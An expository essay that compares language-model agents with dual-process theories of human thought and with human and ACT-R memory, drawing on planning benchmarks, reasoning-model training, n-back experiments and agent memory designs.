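In hybrids such as CogRec, a language model makes suggestions and a separate procedure makes the decision. Many writers see a similar division in ordinary agents and describe it with terms from dual-process theories in psychology, which explain human thinking as the product of two kinds of mental process. On their account, the model is System 1, which produces quick, intuitive answers, and the scaffold adds System 2, which works slowly and deliberately.

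A well-known puzzle illustrates these theories. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is 5 cents, which people usually find only by checking their first thought.

### Two types of thinking

The psychologist Keith Stanovich chose the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for two sets of properties that a dozen or so theories had proposed. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain why they both later stopped using the labels. "System 1" suggests a single system, but it covers many unrelated ones, including emotional reactions, habits and well-practised skills. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and they distinguish the features that define each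 type from those that tend to accompany it.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Does not require working memory; autonomous | Requires working memory; can simulate imagined situations |
| Typical correlates | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative, automatic | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, controlled |

An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from higher-level control. Simulation depends on what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation apart from the real one. Someone who imagines knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone doesn't believe the apple has fallen.

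Speed is correlated with Type 1 processing but does not define it. A person who applies a rule in working memory quickly and carelessly is still using Type 2 processing. A correct answer also does not show which type produced it, because an expert's intuition is often right and deliberate reasoning can go wrong.

Evans and Stanovich's evidence includes experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In one set of studies, participants accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion about cigarettes 71 per cent of the time, but accepted an invalid one with an unbelievable conclusion about millionaires only 10 per cent of the time. When experimenters imposed a time limit, or gave people a second task that occupied working memory, people reasoned less accurately and showed more belief bias. If the added pressure had just made people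 guess, belief should have influenced them less too. The experiments therefore suggest that judging by logic depends on working memory in a way that judging by belief does not.

Both authors favour a version of the theory in which Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not correct it. This version is closest to the usual picture of an agent, in which the model produces an initial output and the rest of the system reviews it.

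### The argument for a dual-process agent

The reasoning behind that picture has four premises and a conclusion:

1. System 1 is fast, automatic and associative.
2. A language model's output is fast, automatic and associative.
3. System 2 is serial and uses working memory.
4. A scaffold supplies serial steps and a working memory.
5. The composite of model and scaffold is therefore a dual-process system.

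Herd's 2023 account of AutoGPT follows this pattern, with the script adding the executive function that the bare model mostly lacked. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) likewise assigns plain language models to System 1 and counts both step-by-step methods and external tools as System 2. It also offers a non-psychological explanation of step-by-step reasoning, namely that each intermediate step may simply make the correct answer a more probable continuation of the text.

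Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*, attribute language models' trouble with multi-step problems mainly to token selection and training. They propose combining language models with a cognitive architecture, and compare the result to fast and slow thinking. They call the comparison an analogy, so their claim is more modest than the conclusion above.

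The modesty is sensible because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. A search engine's autocomplete is also fast, automatic and associative, but adding a notepad would not give it a mind with two kinds of thinking. On the functional reading, the two parts would also have to interact as they do in dual-process theory.

### Sun's proposal: intuition below, symbols above

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun has studied such interactions since long before language models existed. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) argues that language models correspond to human intuition and instinct. His theory distinguishes implicit from explicit processes, but not by their speed. Implicit processes are approximate and work on distributed representations, in which many small features together stand for a concept. Explicit processes are more precise and work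 on symbols and rules.

According to Sun, intuition and language models both work by association and similarity, exploit statistical patterns and develop through long experience. He also cites experiments in which models behaved much as people do. When asked whether a character in a story would hold a false belief, a model answered correctly 74.5 per cent of the time and people 82.7 per cent. In another experiment, a model reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable, which resembles human belief bias.

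Sun's own architecture, Clarion, has four subsystems: one for action, one for reasoning and memory, one for motivation, and one for regulating the other three. Each has an implicit level made of neural networks and an explicit level made of symbols and rules. A concept such as "dog" has one node at the explicit level, linked to many features at the implicit level, so activity at either level can trigger activity at the other. Clarion can also extract an explicit rule from a skill learned through practice, and can turn a rule into a skill by using it repeatedly.

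Sun's proposed version, Clarion_L, uses language models for the implicit level. One model provides intuition in the subsystem for reasoning and memory, and another provides instinct in the subsystem for action. His evidence that the two levels learn faster and perform better together comes mostly from earlier work with smaller networks, so it supports the design but does not test Clarion_L itself.

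An ordinary agent has much less at the explicit level. In the shop example, the scaffold stores text about the discount rule but has no rules for drawing conclusions from it. All the reasoning about whether an order of exactly ten should qualify comes from the model. Sun's theory therefore supports comparing the model to intuition, but it gives little support to the claim that a scaffold supplies the explicit level.

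### LLM-Modulo: a proposer and a checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher in automated planning, reaches a similar view from engineering. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a large language model (LLM) as a giant "pseudo System 1". Its main theoretical reason is that an LLM takes constant time to produce the next token. Deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements takes vastly more work in some cases than in others, but a model asked for only a yes or a no doesn't take longer over the hard ones.

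Their remedy is a loop in which the model guesses and other programs check:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Translators, often language models themselves, convert the plan into the formats that the checkers require.
3. Several checkers, called critics, examine it. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether every action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models.
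4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when the hard critics accept a plan or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

If the hard critics are correct, the loop is sound, meaning that every plan it outputs is correct, at least under the critics' description of the world. But it is not complete, because the model may never propose a plan that works. In the shop example, the automatic tests act as a hard critic.

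Kambhampati and colleagues insist on external critics because models of the time were bad at checking their own answers. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It solved fewer problems when it criticised its own answers than when it answered only once, because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

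The best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded only 0.7 per cent of the time on a travel-planning benchmark, where an itinerary has to satisfy limits such as a budget. Adding critics, which check the plan for faults, raised the rate about sixfold. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes how that system's controller returns the plan to the model whenever any critic finds a fault, and stops after ten rounds.

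This resembles Evans and Stanovich's theory in that a default proposal comes first and a correction may follow. But in people, the same mind produces both, and whether they reconsider depends partly on how right the first answer feels. The critics in LLM-Modulo are separate from the model and examine every proposal, however confident the model is.

### Whether the features of System 1 belong together

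The argument starts from the features attributed to System 1, which is said to be fast, automatic and associative. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned whether two-system theories were coherent and whether the evidence supported them. One of their main objections was that the features attributed to each system do not reliably occur together.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, go further and argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, intention, controllability and efficiency are correlated in the way the division into two types requires. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, describes some of their examples. Skilled typists don't consciously monitor each keystroke, but they never start typing without intending to. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, people can't stop "10 cents" from coming to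 mind, which looks like System 1. But it comes to mind only when they are trying to solve the puzzle, and acting on an intention is supposed to belong to System 2.

Dual-process theorists reply that this criticism attacks a theory they no longer hold. Evans and Stanovich had already argued that a single dichotomous property can separate the types if it is both necessary and sufficient. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, repeat the point in reply to Melnikoff and Bargh. The rejoinder is that a defining feature would generate no predictions if it correlated with nothing else, and that the same theorists still describe Type 1 processing as fast and undemanding in their other work.

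Both sides are partly right. Evans and Stanovich do make predictions, such as how a second task affects belief bias, and these depend on a link between working memory and performance. But many people who use the theory treat its whole list of features as a package. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that after their concessions, their theory looks much like the single-process theory they reject.

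Given this dispute, a language model's resemblance to System 1 in speed and association supports few conclusions. If System 1's features don't always occur together, a model's quick, associative output doesn't show that it can't follow rules or plan ahead, so researchers have to test each ability separately. If only the defining feature matters, comparing a model to System 1 means claiming that its output doesn't require working memory, which is different from the claim in the argument.

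### One token, one answer or a long trace

Whether a model's output requires working memory depends on how much of the output one considers. Take the sum 17 × 24, which for most people is a System 2 task. The model might do any of the following:

| Unit | What happens | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| A forward pass | The network computes probabilities for one next token | Type 1: a single pass with no written intermediate results |
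| A direct answer | The model outputs "408" at once | Mostly Type 1: at most a few passes, with no written working |
| A reasoning trace | The model writes 10 × 24 = 240, then 7 × 24 = 168, then 240 + 168 = 408 | Type 2 in part: later passes use results that earlier passes wrote down |

Kambhampati and colleagues' point about constant time applies to the forward pass but not to a trace, because a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. They acknowledge this in a note, but regard step-by-step prompts and training as changing the original task. The forward pass is also slightly more complex than the table suggests, since some intermediate steps may happen inside it without appearing in the text.

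The essay on working memory and System 1 explains how the same mechanism could underlie both types of thinking. Someone working out 17 × 24 may automatically recall that 10 × 24 is 240, hold that in working memory, and then retrieve the next piece. Type 2 thinking would then consist largely of Type 1 steps, with working memory carrying results from one to the next. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly treats intuition as an immediate response or a short chain of thought, and deliberation as a long chain that people learn to use when several answers compete. On either account, each of a language model's forward passes could be System 1 and the whole trace System 2, without a scaffold.

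AI researchers have often applied the labels to entire models instead. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) calls a model System 1 if it responds directly and System 2 if it writes out intermediate steps, or "weak" System 2 if it does so only because of a prompt. This classifies a model by what it usually writes, whereas the psychological theories classify processes, and the same model can answer one question directly and reason at length about another.

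Calling even a direct answer Type 1 raises another problem. In CoALA, the scaffold builds the prompt from working memory. If everything in the prompt counts as working memory, then every forward pass uses working memory, and nothing a language model does is Type 1. A more useful test is whether an answer depends on intermediate results that the model must store and reread. Researchers can check this by forbidding the model to write out intermediate steps. If its answers stay equally good, the task didn't need stored steps. This is roughly like occupying a person's working memory with a second task, except that the second task only competes for the store, while the ban on writing removes it.

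Such a comparison would describe behaviour but would not show whether the underlying processes resemble human ones. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) compares direct answers to Type 1 processing and step-by-step reasoning to Type 2, but likewise calls the parallel functional rather than mechanistic.

### What a loop of code adds

A scaffold supplies storage and repetition, as Codex's loop does, but these are not enough for deliberation. The loop in the shop example would run the same way if the model's commands were random. In LLM-Modulo, the controller can simply be a program that sends each criticism to the model in turn.

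Type 2 processing also requires simulation, to which the scaffold contributes modestly. When the model writes that an edit to `pricing.py` might fix the test, the file stays unchanged until the scaffold carries out an edit command. This keeps the supposition separate from the real state of the software, as decoupling requires. A scaffold could also let the agent try the edit on a copy. In either case, the model has to generate the edit and predict its likely effects.

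The absence of deliberation in any line of the scaffold's code is not enough reason to reject the comparison, since dual-process theorists don't generally believe in a small deliberator inside the head either. Evans describes Type 2 systems as temporary committees that rapid, preconscious processes assemble for a particular problem (quoted in the essay on working memory). Deliberation could similarly arise from a simple loop and a model working together. The whole system would then be what deliberates, so calling the scaffold its System 2 would be misleading. How much each part contributes to choosing the next step is a separate question about executive control.

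### Models trained to reason at length

The argument that deliberation belongs in the scaffold was strongest when models answered directly unless prompted to reason. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before their final answer without being prompted to. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) describes OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as a move from fast, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking.

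Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and adjusts the network to make them more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover newer models, explains how DeepSeek did it. The researchers began with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model was rewarded for reaching the known solution or writing code that ran correctly, and for placing its reasoning between the required markers. The researchers didn't have to supply examples of good reasoning or grade the individual steps.

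The learning method, group relative policy optimization, compares several replies to the same problem. If reply *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight replies. Two are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct reply has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program makes the tokens of the correct replies more probable and those of the wrong replies less probable. If the correct replies tend to be those in which the model broke the problem into parts or checked its result, the model learns to do these things more often.

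The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so the developers trained the full R1 in four stages. They first trained it on selected examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Next they had the model generate many answers, kept the best and trained on a mixture of about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and added rewards from neural networks that predict people's preferences.

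This training gives the network's parameters the habits of breaking down a problem, trying an approach and checking it, which the argument had assigned to the scaffold. The network still relies on a store outside its parameters, because its intermediate results are text that it has to read again. The loop that adds each token to that text is the same one every language model uses to produce a reply. A reasoning model can therefore do much of what the theory assigns to System 2 without a scaffold in the usual sense.

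*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* cites several studies in which longer chains of thought made models less accurate, and compares this effect to overthinking in people.

### Planning before and after the change

Planning is a good test of these claims because it requires working out the effects of actions before taking them, and a program can check the result exactly. Many of the early tests used Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the structure of the problems but gives the actions and objects misleading names. The new names don't affect a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on familiar wording should do worse.

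The 2023 and 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. The problems had three to five blocks, and each percentage is the share of plans that were correct.

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no worked example | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, no worked example | 59% | 0% |
| Language model with an external checker, up to 15 rounds | 82% | about 10% |
| o1-preview, a reasoning model | 97.8% | 52.8% |

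Kambhampati and colleagues reported the results in the first three rows, which fit their argument well. The models often failed alone, and adding a checker helped a great deal except on the Mystery problems, where the models rarely proposed anything worth checking. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported the results in the last row, where o1-preview without a checker did better on both kinds of problem than the earlier models did with one.

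The first reasoning models still had clear limits. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the performance of o1-preview, a "large reasoning model" (LRM), fell quickly as the required plans grew longer. On one version of the Mystery problems, o1-preview solved 247 of 600 and took 82 seconds per problem on average. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

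In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test and report results for models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training. The domains include delivering goods, running lifts and pushing boxes through a maze. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks and some needed more than 1,000 steps.

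Each model received a formal description of the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The model had no tools and had to output a complete plan, which a validation program checked. For comparison, three leading conventional planners had 30 minutes for each problem. In a second version of the test, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string.

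| System | Solved, meaningful names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar, conventional planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu, conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than any of the conventional planners. It was weaker than Scorpion Maidu in some domains, such as directing planetary rovers, and stronger in others, such as making sandwiches for children. The models could also sustain long plans, such as GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for a lift problem.

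Every successful model did worse with random names, so the models use the meanings of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, and may have benefited from similar problems in its training. But in the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems in total. It used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, in some cases reaching the limit of 65,536. A model that uses more computation on a harder version of a problem does not fit the constant-time picture of System 1, even though each token comes from a single forward pass.

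These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan without outside help. They are somewhat weaker evidence about why GPT-5 does better than GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think the advantage probably comes from GPT-5's training in reasoning, but the two models may differ in other ways. The conventional planners also still use far less computing power. They typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

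External checkers are still useful for telling valid plans from invalid ones, though not for supplying an ability that the model lacks. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the ordinary problems. Sun gives another reason to keep some symbolic reasoning outside the model, while allowing that larger models might eventually do all of it themselves. He notes that people can inspect and control a separate set of rules much more easily than reasoning trained into a network.

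## Memory: what context windows and stored notes share with human and ACT-R memory

Reasoning models store their intermediate steps as text, which can be compared to human working memory. Psychologists can test how similar the two are because they have measured both the successes and failures of human memory.

### The marks of working memory

Baddeley's theory divides working memory into parts. The phonological loop holds sounds for a second or two, or longer if a person silently repeats them, as they might with a phone number. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images, and the central executive directs attention. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which combines material from the other parts and from long-term memory.

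Other theories draw the divisions differently, but most agree on four features. Capacity is small. Adults can typically repeat about seven digits, and in 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four chunks, or meaningful groups. People must maintain the contents through rehearsal or attention. They can update the contents, for example by replacing a running total with a new one. Similar items interfere with each other, so someone who parks in a different bay every day may walk to yesterday's bay.

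Psychologists disagree about why working memory capacity is so small. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2023) describes one theory, the executive attention hypothesis, which holds that capacity is limited mainly by how well people can keep their attention on relevant items when others compete for it. If so, a system with plenty of storage could still have a limited working memory.

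### The agent's stores

An agent's text may be in the prompt, a notes file, or a scratchpad, where the model writes intermediate steps for its own use, as in a reasoning trace. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's memory in the narrow sense as information from the current attempt at a task, which would include the prompt and the scratchpad but not a note from last month.

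| Mark | Prompt | Scratchpad | Notes file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small capacity | No: thousands to millions of tokens | Only if a developer limits it | No |
| Active upkeep | No: the scaffold resends the text unchanged | No, while it stays in the prompt | No: the text stays until something deletes it |
| Updating | Weak: new text follows the old | Weak, unless the model can overwrite it | Yes: the model can edit a line |
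| Interference | Yes | Yes | Only once the text is in the prompt |

A context window can hold far more than human short-term memory. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that all six open models tested could repeat lists of 50 digits almost perfectly. Repeating the digits backwards was harder, and the smaller models became less accurate after 15 to 20 digits. People average about seven digits forwards and five backwards.

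Giving a language model a smaller memory capacity does not by itself make its memory work like a person's. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) let models study material, save notes in four slots, and then answer from the notes alone. This brought the models' scores closer to those of 50 human participants, but did not make their mistakes more similar. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the four-slot models, often because the models had dropped the end of the list.

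Text in a prompt doesn't fade either. It is as readable at the last call before compaction as at the first.

### The n-back test

Interference is harder to judge from a description of the stores, so researchers have tested for it. In an n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In the sequence T, R, T, the last letter is a match for 2-back. The relevant letters change at every step, so the task requires updating and resistance to interference as well as storage. Researchers usually score it by sensitivity:

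d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone who reports 69 per cent of the matches and wrongly reports 31 per cent of the non-matches has a d′ of about 1.

Gong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 50 sequences of 24 letters at each level of the n-back task. Its sensitivity fell to about 1 at 3-back, and they concluded that its working-memory limit was about three, much like people's.

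Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were failing for a reason other than limited memory. They made each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9 per cent of the time, because it was consistently doing 1-back. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but drifted to 1-back about halfway through. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99 per cent of the time, and still 57 per cent of the time on 10-back. So a model with a low score may have misunderstood the task or lost track of it, rather than reached the limit of its memory.

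Results from 2026 further weaken the idea of a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues found that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were close to perfect on tasks up to 3-back. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a two-layer transformer can learn to solve such tasks perfectly when trained on them. General-purpose models still showed interference in the same study, probably because of what they learn in training rather than a lack of capacity.

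In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) looked inside 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters for the cause of their errors on the n-back task. The models had to answer with a single symbol and could not reason in writing. Their median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. They were especially bad at rejecting lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. At 2-back, they accepted as matches 79 per cent of the lures just before or after the correct position, but only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

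A transformer uses attention to weight and combine information from earlier tokens. A model that misses an n-back match might be attending to the wrong letter, or attending to the right one but using its information incorrectly. Gong measured which positions the most important attention components focused on. When models missed a match, these components were off target only 16 per cent of the time at 2-back and 7 per cent at 3-back. Sharpening their focus raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters were in the other positions raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, this removal raised 3-back sensitivity from 1.60 to 3.38. The method requires knowing the correct position in advance, so it locates the fault but is not a practical remedy.

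This result fits theories in which people fail because available items compete when they are needed. It is stronger evidence of a shared feature than similar scores would be, because Gong manipulated the competing information and performance changed as predicted. But the result comes from one task and fairly small models, and the near-perfect scores of newer models show that the effect need not be noticeable in ordinary use.

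### Old values and new ones

Agents more often face another kind of interference, which occurs when a fact changes during a task. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values for 46 categories, such as "visual art", and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were older values. Telling the models to forget earlier values helped little. Wang and Sun contrast this with experiments on people, whose recall declines at first and then levels off, apparently because they detach outdated values before storing new ones.

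Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first value in a category or the latest. With 300 values per category, the models recalled the first correctly about 25 per cent of the time and the latest 3 per cent of the time. In every model, old values disrupted recall of new ones more than the reverse across the full range of tests. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, although the result depends on the procedure. The gap varied greatly between models. OpenAI's o1 ranked first at recalling initial values and 35th at recalling the latest, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well at both.

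Interference also seems to impair recall in ways other than using up space. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports that interference lowered recall even when models had only one pair of items to remember. It cut the number of pairs they could handle roughly in half when measured against performance without interference, but hardly changed that number when measured against each model's best performance under interference.

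Two versions of the shop's discount condition in one prompt are unlikely to cause trouble, but fifty might. Reopening the file puts the current text at the end of the prompt, though Wang and Sun's results suggest that a late position is not always enough. Compaction might help more because it can remove the outdated versions altogether. This would help the agent much as detaching old values helps people.

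### ACT-R's buffers and its rule for retrieval

ACT-R instead handles the problem by keeping very little information available to its rules at a time. It has separate modules for functions such as vision, movement, the current goal and long-term facts. Each module communicates with the rest through a buffer that holds a single chunk, which is a small structure of related facts. The rules can test only what is in the buffers. Fan and Lan describe these buffers as typed, meaning each accepts a particular kind of content. An agent's prompt, by contrast, usually combines the goal, the latest test results and retrieved notes in one text.

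A rule that needs a long-term fact sends a request, and ACT-R returns the matching chunk with the highest activation. If no chunk reaches a threshold, retrieval fails. The basic part of activation depends on past use:

B = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^−*d*)

Here *t*ⱼ is the number of seconds since the *j*th use, and the decay rate *d* is usually 0.5. Related chunks in the buffers and random noise can also add to the total. When context and noise add nothing, retrieval takes *F* × e^−B seconds, where *F* is a constant that modellers fit to the data.

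Suppose an ACT-R model of a programmer used the fact "the discount rule is in two files" 10 and 100 seconds ago:

B = ln(10^−0.5 + 100^−0.5) = ln(0.316 + 0.100) ≈ −0.88

After another 100 seconds without use, the times are 110 and 200 seconds:

B = ln(110^−0.5 + 200^−0.5) = ln(0.095 + 0.071) ≈ −1.80

If *F* is 0.35 seconds, retrieval slows from about 0.84 to 2.1 seconds. Suppose the model retrieves the fact at that point and again 10 seconds later. With three past uses by then, B is about −0.74 and retrieval takes 0.73 seconds, less than the initial 0.84.

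John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, and his colleagues built the rule to fit two regularities in human recall. Forgetting is rapid at first and then slows, roughly following a power of time, and practice improves recall by less and less, roughly following a power of the amount of practice. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler found similar patterns in the world. The chance that a word would appear in a *New York Times* headline, for example, depended on how recently and how often it had appeared before, much as recall does. They argued that human memory makes facts available according to how likely people are to need them. The simple rule does not explain why people remember material longer when they spread out their practice, so Philip Pavlik and Anderson later let each use decay at its own rate.

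### How agents choose what to retrieve

The best-known rule of this kind for language-model agents comes from *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023). Park and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. The scaffold stored what a character saw and did as a list of sentences, and retrieved those with the highest scores:

score = recency + importance + relevance

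*Generative Agents* scored memories on recency, importance and relevance, and scaled each score to lie between 0 and 1. Before scaling, recency was 0.995 to the power *h*, where *h* was the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. The model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when it was stored, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance was the similarity between the memory and the current situation.

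The recency term resembles ACT-R's decay but follows a different curve. Before scaling, it is still 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. In ACT-R, one use of a fact counts only about a fifth as much after a day as after an hour, and declines slowly from then on. The characters' recency score also depends only on when a memory was last retrieved, not on how often. Park and colleagues judged the system by how believable its characters were rather than by its fit to recall data.

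Many other agents use vector search alone. An embedding model converts each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The scaffold converts a description of the current situation the same way and retrieves the notes with the closest vectors. Notes therefore do not become harder to find with age or easier to find with use.

MemGPT (Packer and colleagues, 2023) was modelled on a computer's operating system rather than a mind. An operating system can make a computer seem to have more fast memory than it does by moving blocks of data, called pages, to and from disk. MemGPT treats the prompt as the fast memory. When the prompt is nearly full, the scaffold warns the model, which can save important facts through tool calls. The scaffold then replaces older messages with a summary, but the model can still search for the originals. Letta,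 MemGPT's successor, also lets the model rewrite labelled blocks of text in the prompt. The comparison with an operating system is imperfect because ordinary programs don't manage their own paging, while MemGPT relies on the model to decide what to save and look up.

| System | Decay | Competition | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Yes, fast and then slow | Yes, by activation | Yes: every use counts |
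| *Generative Agents* | Yes, at a constant rate | Yes, by total score | In part: only the last retrieval counts |
| Vector search alone | No | Yes, by similarity | No |
| MemGPT and Letta | No, but older messages leave the prompt | Yes, in searches | Only if the model rewrites what it stored |

Other agents do learn from use. Fan and Lan give their highest depth score to AgeMem, in which experience changes how the agent manages its memory. They also warn against treating any searchable store as equivalent to ACT-R's memory. A searchable store can also supply a past fact, but in ACT-R activation determines both which fact is retrieved and how long retrieval takes.

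An engineer may have good reasons not to copy every feature of human and ACT-R memory. Past use is a sensible way to predict which of ten thousand notes an agent will need next, but it works poorly for rules such as "never edit the tests", which may go unused for months and then matter a great deal.

### Holding an unspoken item

All these systems store text, but people can also keep something in mind without saying or writing it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used three games to test 17 models for this ability in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*.

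In the number game, they told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. A scripted reply said that it had done so. They then asked, "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and in separate conversations asked about 2, 3 and so on, 200 times each. If a model settles on one number before it hears the question, its rates of answering yes should add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

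For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. A model could also pass the test without memory by always choosing 7, which would give a total of exactly 1.

In the second game, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of known objects. It contradicted itself after 75 questions on average, and answered all 250 without contradicting itself in only 13.5 per cent of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden object, but their control experiment suggests this is only part of the explanation. Even when they told GPT-4o the object at each step and gave it the correct rankings, it finished just 27.5 per cent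 of games without a contradiction.

The third game was a number trick in which the model had to choose four numbers, mentally rearrange and discard them, and end with two that matched. Among the models without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B did best, succeeding 26 per cent of the time, and most succeeded less than 6 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which could write out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 attempts.

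*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in agents with memory systems. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model for the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, taken from five that fitted the game so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the other candidates.

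Four open models given only the public conversation passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. Adding one of four existing memory systems made little difference, with pass rates of 0 to 14 per cent, because these systems store and retrieve text from the conversation, which never included the secret word. When the scaffold made the models update a short private text at every turn, they passed in 76 to 100 per cent of games. Qwen3-32B's pass rate fell from 92 to 12 per cent when the scaffold left the timing of updates to the model. In a medical role-play, it passed only 18 per cent of the time even with updates at every turn, and it often gave the secret away.

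Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent limited to the public conversation can't do the task. Suppose the board shows `_ _ z z`, and the word could be "jazz" or "fuzz". If the player guesses A, the correct reply depends on the word, but the model sees the same conversation in both cases, so its reply probabilities are the same and it can't be reliably right in both. The argument assumes either word could have been the secret. A program that always chose "jazz" would play consistently without any memory, so the proof shows only that such an agent can't keep a freely chosen secret.

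These experiments concern what lasts from one reply to the next. Researchers have found by looking inside models that, within a single reply, a network can represent things it doesn't write.

### Memory or external record

Huang and colleagues regard scratchpads and databases as workarounds for a language model's lack of working memory. They liken these tools to a calculator, which makes arithmetic easy but doesn't show that its user can add. Baldelli and colleagues call the private text in their Hangman agent a working memory. The two groups largely agree about how such systems behave but disagree about whether a working memory has to be inside the network.

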